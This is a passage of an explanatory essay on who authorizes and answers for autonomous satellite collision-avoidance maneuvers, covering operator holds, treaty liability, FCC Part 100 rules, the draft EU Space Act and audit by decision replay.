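Suppose a satellite is due to make an avoidance burn in 30 minutes when its operator commands it to hold. The other satellite's operator may have just agreed to move, or a new warning may show another object on the planned path. In either case, the satellite should follow the command because its operator has better information.

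An analyst could also order a hold by mistake, for instance after looking at an old warning that shows little risk. It is safer to check for this on the ground, where software can compare the analyst's data with the data behind the satellite's plan and warn the analyst before the command goes out. If the satellite compared the dates itself and refused the hold, the operator would lose the reliable abort that NASA's handbook calls for.

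A hold needs more care when the satellite's maneuver is part of an agreement with another operator. If the satellite is committed to resolving the conjunction, the other satellite will stay on its path, and a hold leaves neither avoiding the collision. The operator has to withdraw the commitment at the same time, for example by changing "claimed" to "refused" on a shared board like the one in the Starling experiment. If two satellites have agreed on matching burns over a direct radio link, as in one of ESA's designs, a hold that reaches only one would leave them following different authorities, as the aircraft did at Überlingen. Unless the operators can stop both burns, they should go ahead as agreed.

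A hold also needs a cutoff, because stopping a burn partway can leave the satellite at greater risk than not maneuvering. Suppose a satellite would pass 200 m behind a fragment, with a σ of 200 m. Another object blocks the path farther back, so the planner shifts the satellite 800 m forward, to pass 600 m ahead of the fragment. The full burn cuts the collision probability (Pc) from 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If a hold stops the burn a quarter of the way through, the predicted miss distance is zero and Pc rises to 1.25 × 10⁻³. Once the burn has started, the satellite should normally finish it unless the thruster is malfunctioning.

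### Who pays for a collision

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states must authorize and continually supervise what their companies do in space. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. That state is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It is liable for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit only if the damage is due to its own fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible.

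The convention does not define fault, and no tribunal has yet applied this rule to a collision in orbit. The best-known claim concerned damage on the ground. In 1978, the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada, which sought compensation and settled with the Soviet Union for 3 million Canadian dollars.

Software is not a person under the convention, so a claimant would have to look for fault in what people did, such as installing an untested update, ignoring another operator's messages or choosing a reckless threshold. A collision would not prove fault by itself, since even a careful policy leaves some risk. At a Pc of 5 × 10⁻⁵, SpaceX would move its satellite and most operators would not, so there is no agreed standard for calling either choice negligent. Licensing rules and NASA's handbook could help a court or claims commission decide what a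 careful operator would have done.

Human approval would not necessarily protect an operator, because the person who approved a bad burn might be at fault. Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who gave the last instruction. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that ran the Zurich control center, three of them managers, of negligent homicide over the Überlingen midair collision.

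Governments bring claims under the convention against other governments, and it does not cover damage that a state's space object does to that state's own nationals. If two American companies' satellites collided, the owners would normally have to turn to domestic law or their contracts. If the United States had to compensate another country for a company's mistake, it would need a way to recover the money. The FCC sought comment on indemnification and on maneuverability requirements in a notice in the Federal Register (2020).

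### American rules

SpaceX files half-yearly reports under commitments that it volunteered and the FCC wrote into two license orders, in April 2021 and December 2022. It has to report how many conjunctions it identified, how many led to a maneuver or to coordination, and what difficulties arose in collision avoidance. It also reports satellites it removed from service. The company complains that few other operators have to report their maneuvers and wants the same requirement to apply to all of them.

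New FCC licensing rules, known as Part 100, partly address this. The commissioners adopted them on July 22 in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). The rules had not yet taken effect in early November, according to Legal 500's *FCC’s Spectrum Abundance Report And Order* (2026). They cover operators with US licenses and foreign operators with permission to serve the US market.

License applicants must describe the capability and reliability of their maneuvering systems, "if any", so a satellite outside geostationary orbit does not need a thruster. Under the FCC's order, an operator that receives a conjunction warning must take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk. The matching statement in license applications refers only to "appropriate steps", such as contacting the other operator, sharing data and changing the satellite's operations. The milder wording is easier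 to apply because a satellite can receive hundreds of warnings a week.

Operators must send accurate and timely ephemerides, with covariances and planned maneuvers, to the US military and at least one approved American tracking service. The FCC encourages operators in low orbit to update this data every eight hours but does not yet require it. One company proposed an update every second, which the FCC thought too demanding for some systems. Eight hours suits traditional operators but is too slow for two fleets that both decide on maneuvers within a few hours. The FCC is now asking whether to require more frequent updates.

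Each operator must name someone responsible for collision avoidance who is available around the clock and has authority to make operational decisions. If the rule works as intended, an operator in ESA's position in the Aeolus case would reach a person who could agree on a maneuver. The rule does not require that person to review the software's plans.

Operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit will also have to file safety reports every six months. These reports must include the number of conjunctions and how many led to action, but not the difficulties that SpaceX has to describe. The new rule would not require other operators to publish anything like SpaceX's list of 22 failed avoidance cases, which is among the most useful evidence about onboard decisions. NASA wanted the reports to cover high-risk events and ephemeris quality. The FCC declined for now because of the burden on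 operators, but it is seeking further comment.

Part 100 already uses a form of pre-authorization for some spacecraft. According to the National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 5)*, an operator of a servicing vehicle or other craft with a changeable orbit can apply for a range of altitudes and inclinations, then move within it without seeking a license change each time. The license covers where the spacecraft may operate, not whether software or a person should choose a particular burn.

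The rules may face a political challenge. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee believe collision procedures fall outside the FCC's authority over radio spectrum. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr replied that the agency has the authority to adopt debris rules that protect communications facilities in space, as it has done since 2004.

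### The proposed EU Space Act

In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would set common rules for space activities, including duties on trackability, maneuverability and collision avoidance. The member states' negotiators have since worked from a compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), dated March 30.

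The draft's main change for collision avoidance, according to a legal analysis on eh.at, is a working system of priorities between spacecraft. It replaces a largely declaratory provision on orbital traffic and has no real precedent in binding EU law. The draft also tightens reporting duties.

The EU Space Act is not yet law. In May, member states still disagreed about its scope, governance, and treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version on November 19 by 72 votes to one. Negotiations were still under way on December 3, according to LSDI's *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius*.

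The committee's version would treat certain license applications as approved if the authority missed its deadline. A US Senate bill, S. 3639, has a similar clause, and the Federation of American Scientists worries that this would make it harder for the United States to meet its supervision duties under the Outer Space Treaty. Under such a clause, an operator could get permission for a whole fleet even if the regulator had not finished checking how the satellites avoid collisions.

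### Does a person have to approve each maneuver?

The two space treaties, SpaceX's reporting conditions and Part 100's collision avoidance rules do not require a person to approve each maneuver. NASA's handbook is not legally binding, and the abort it recommends is compatible with pre-authorization. The EU's priority system would determine which spacecraft has to give way, not who or what at the operator approves the burn.

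An operator can require human approval for its own maneuvers, as Iridium does, and a regulator could make it a condition of a particular license. Otherwise, the law leaves the choice to the operator and holds the operator or its government responsible for the result.

### Central control or audit afterwards

A regulator that wanted more control could let a central authority decide which satellite moves. Newman and Hejduk doubt that countries would accept this, and an authority that had to approve every burn would bring back the delays of human review. A priority rule like the EU's is less intrusive because operators can apply it without waiting for a decision. But it may pick a satellite that cannot move. It would therefore work best as a default that applies if neither operator has claimed the conjunction by a set time.

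ESA is developing CREAM, a system that falls between central control and leaving operators to themselves. It could help operators negotiate automatically, refer disagreements to a mediation service, and let regulators monitor whether operators follow the agreed rules. Mediation could work when closest approach is two days away, but with five hours left, operators would need a default in case the mediator did not answer in time.

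Oktenli would leave the authority to order maneuvers with operators. Traffic services such as TraCSS would distribute clearly labeled observations, estimates and nonbinding recommendations, along with the age of the data and the version of the model. Operators would use common terms to state who has accepted responsibility for a maneuver, for what period, and when that arrangement expires.

To check whether a maneuver stayed within the operator's policy, an auditor would need to reconstruct the decision behind it. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that military space systems now make decisions in milliseconds, before any accountable person can reconstruct them. Collision avoidance is slower, so its decisions are easier to reconstruct, but only if the operator keeps the right records. For each decision, those records would need to include the warnings and positions the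 software used, its version and its threshold for maneuvering, the paths it rejected, and the permission under which it acted.

Those records would be large but manageable. If 9,800 satellites each plan every ten minutes, they make about 1.4 million plans a day, or 14 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes per plan. An auditor could rerun the same software on the recorded data and check automatically that it produces the same plan and stays within its permission. The replay would also cover decisions not to move.

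Replay cannot show that the policy is sound, because software that correctly applies a bad threshold would pass. Auditors would also have to review the threshold and compare the predictions with later tracking. A regulator can enforce an audit only where it can withhold a license or access to its market, so the FCC could not impose one on a Chinese constellation that does not serve the United States.

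An audit cannot undo a collision, so auditors can help prevent one only by finding violations among maneuvers that ended safely. Starlink alone performs more than a thousand such maneuvers a day, but a regulator would see only the totals in the reports that Part 100 requires.
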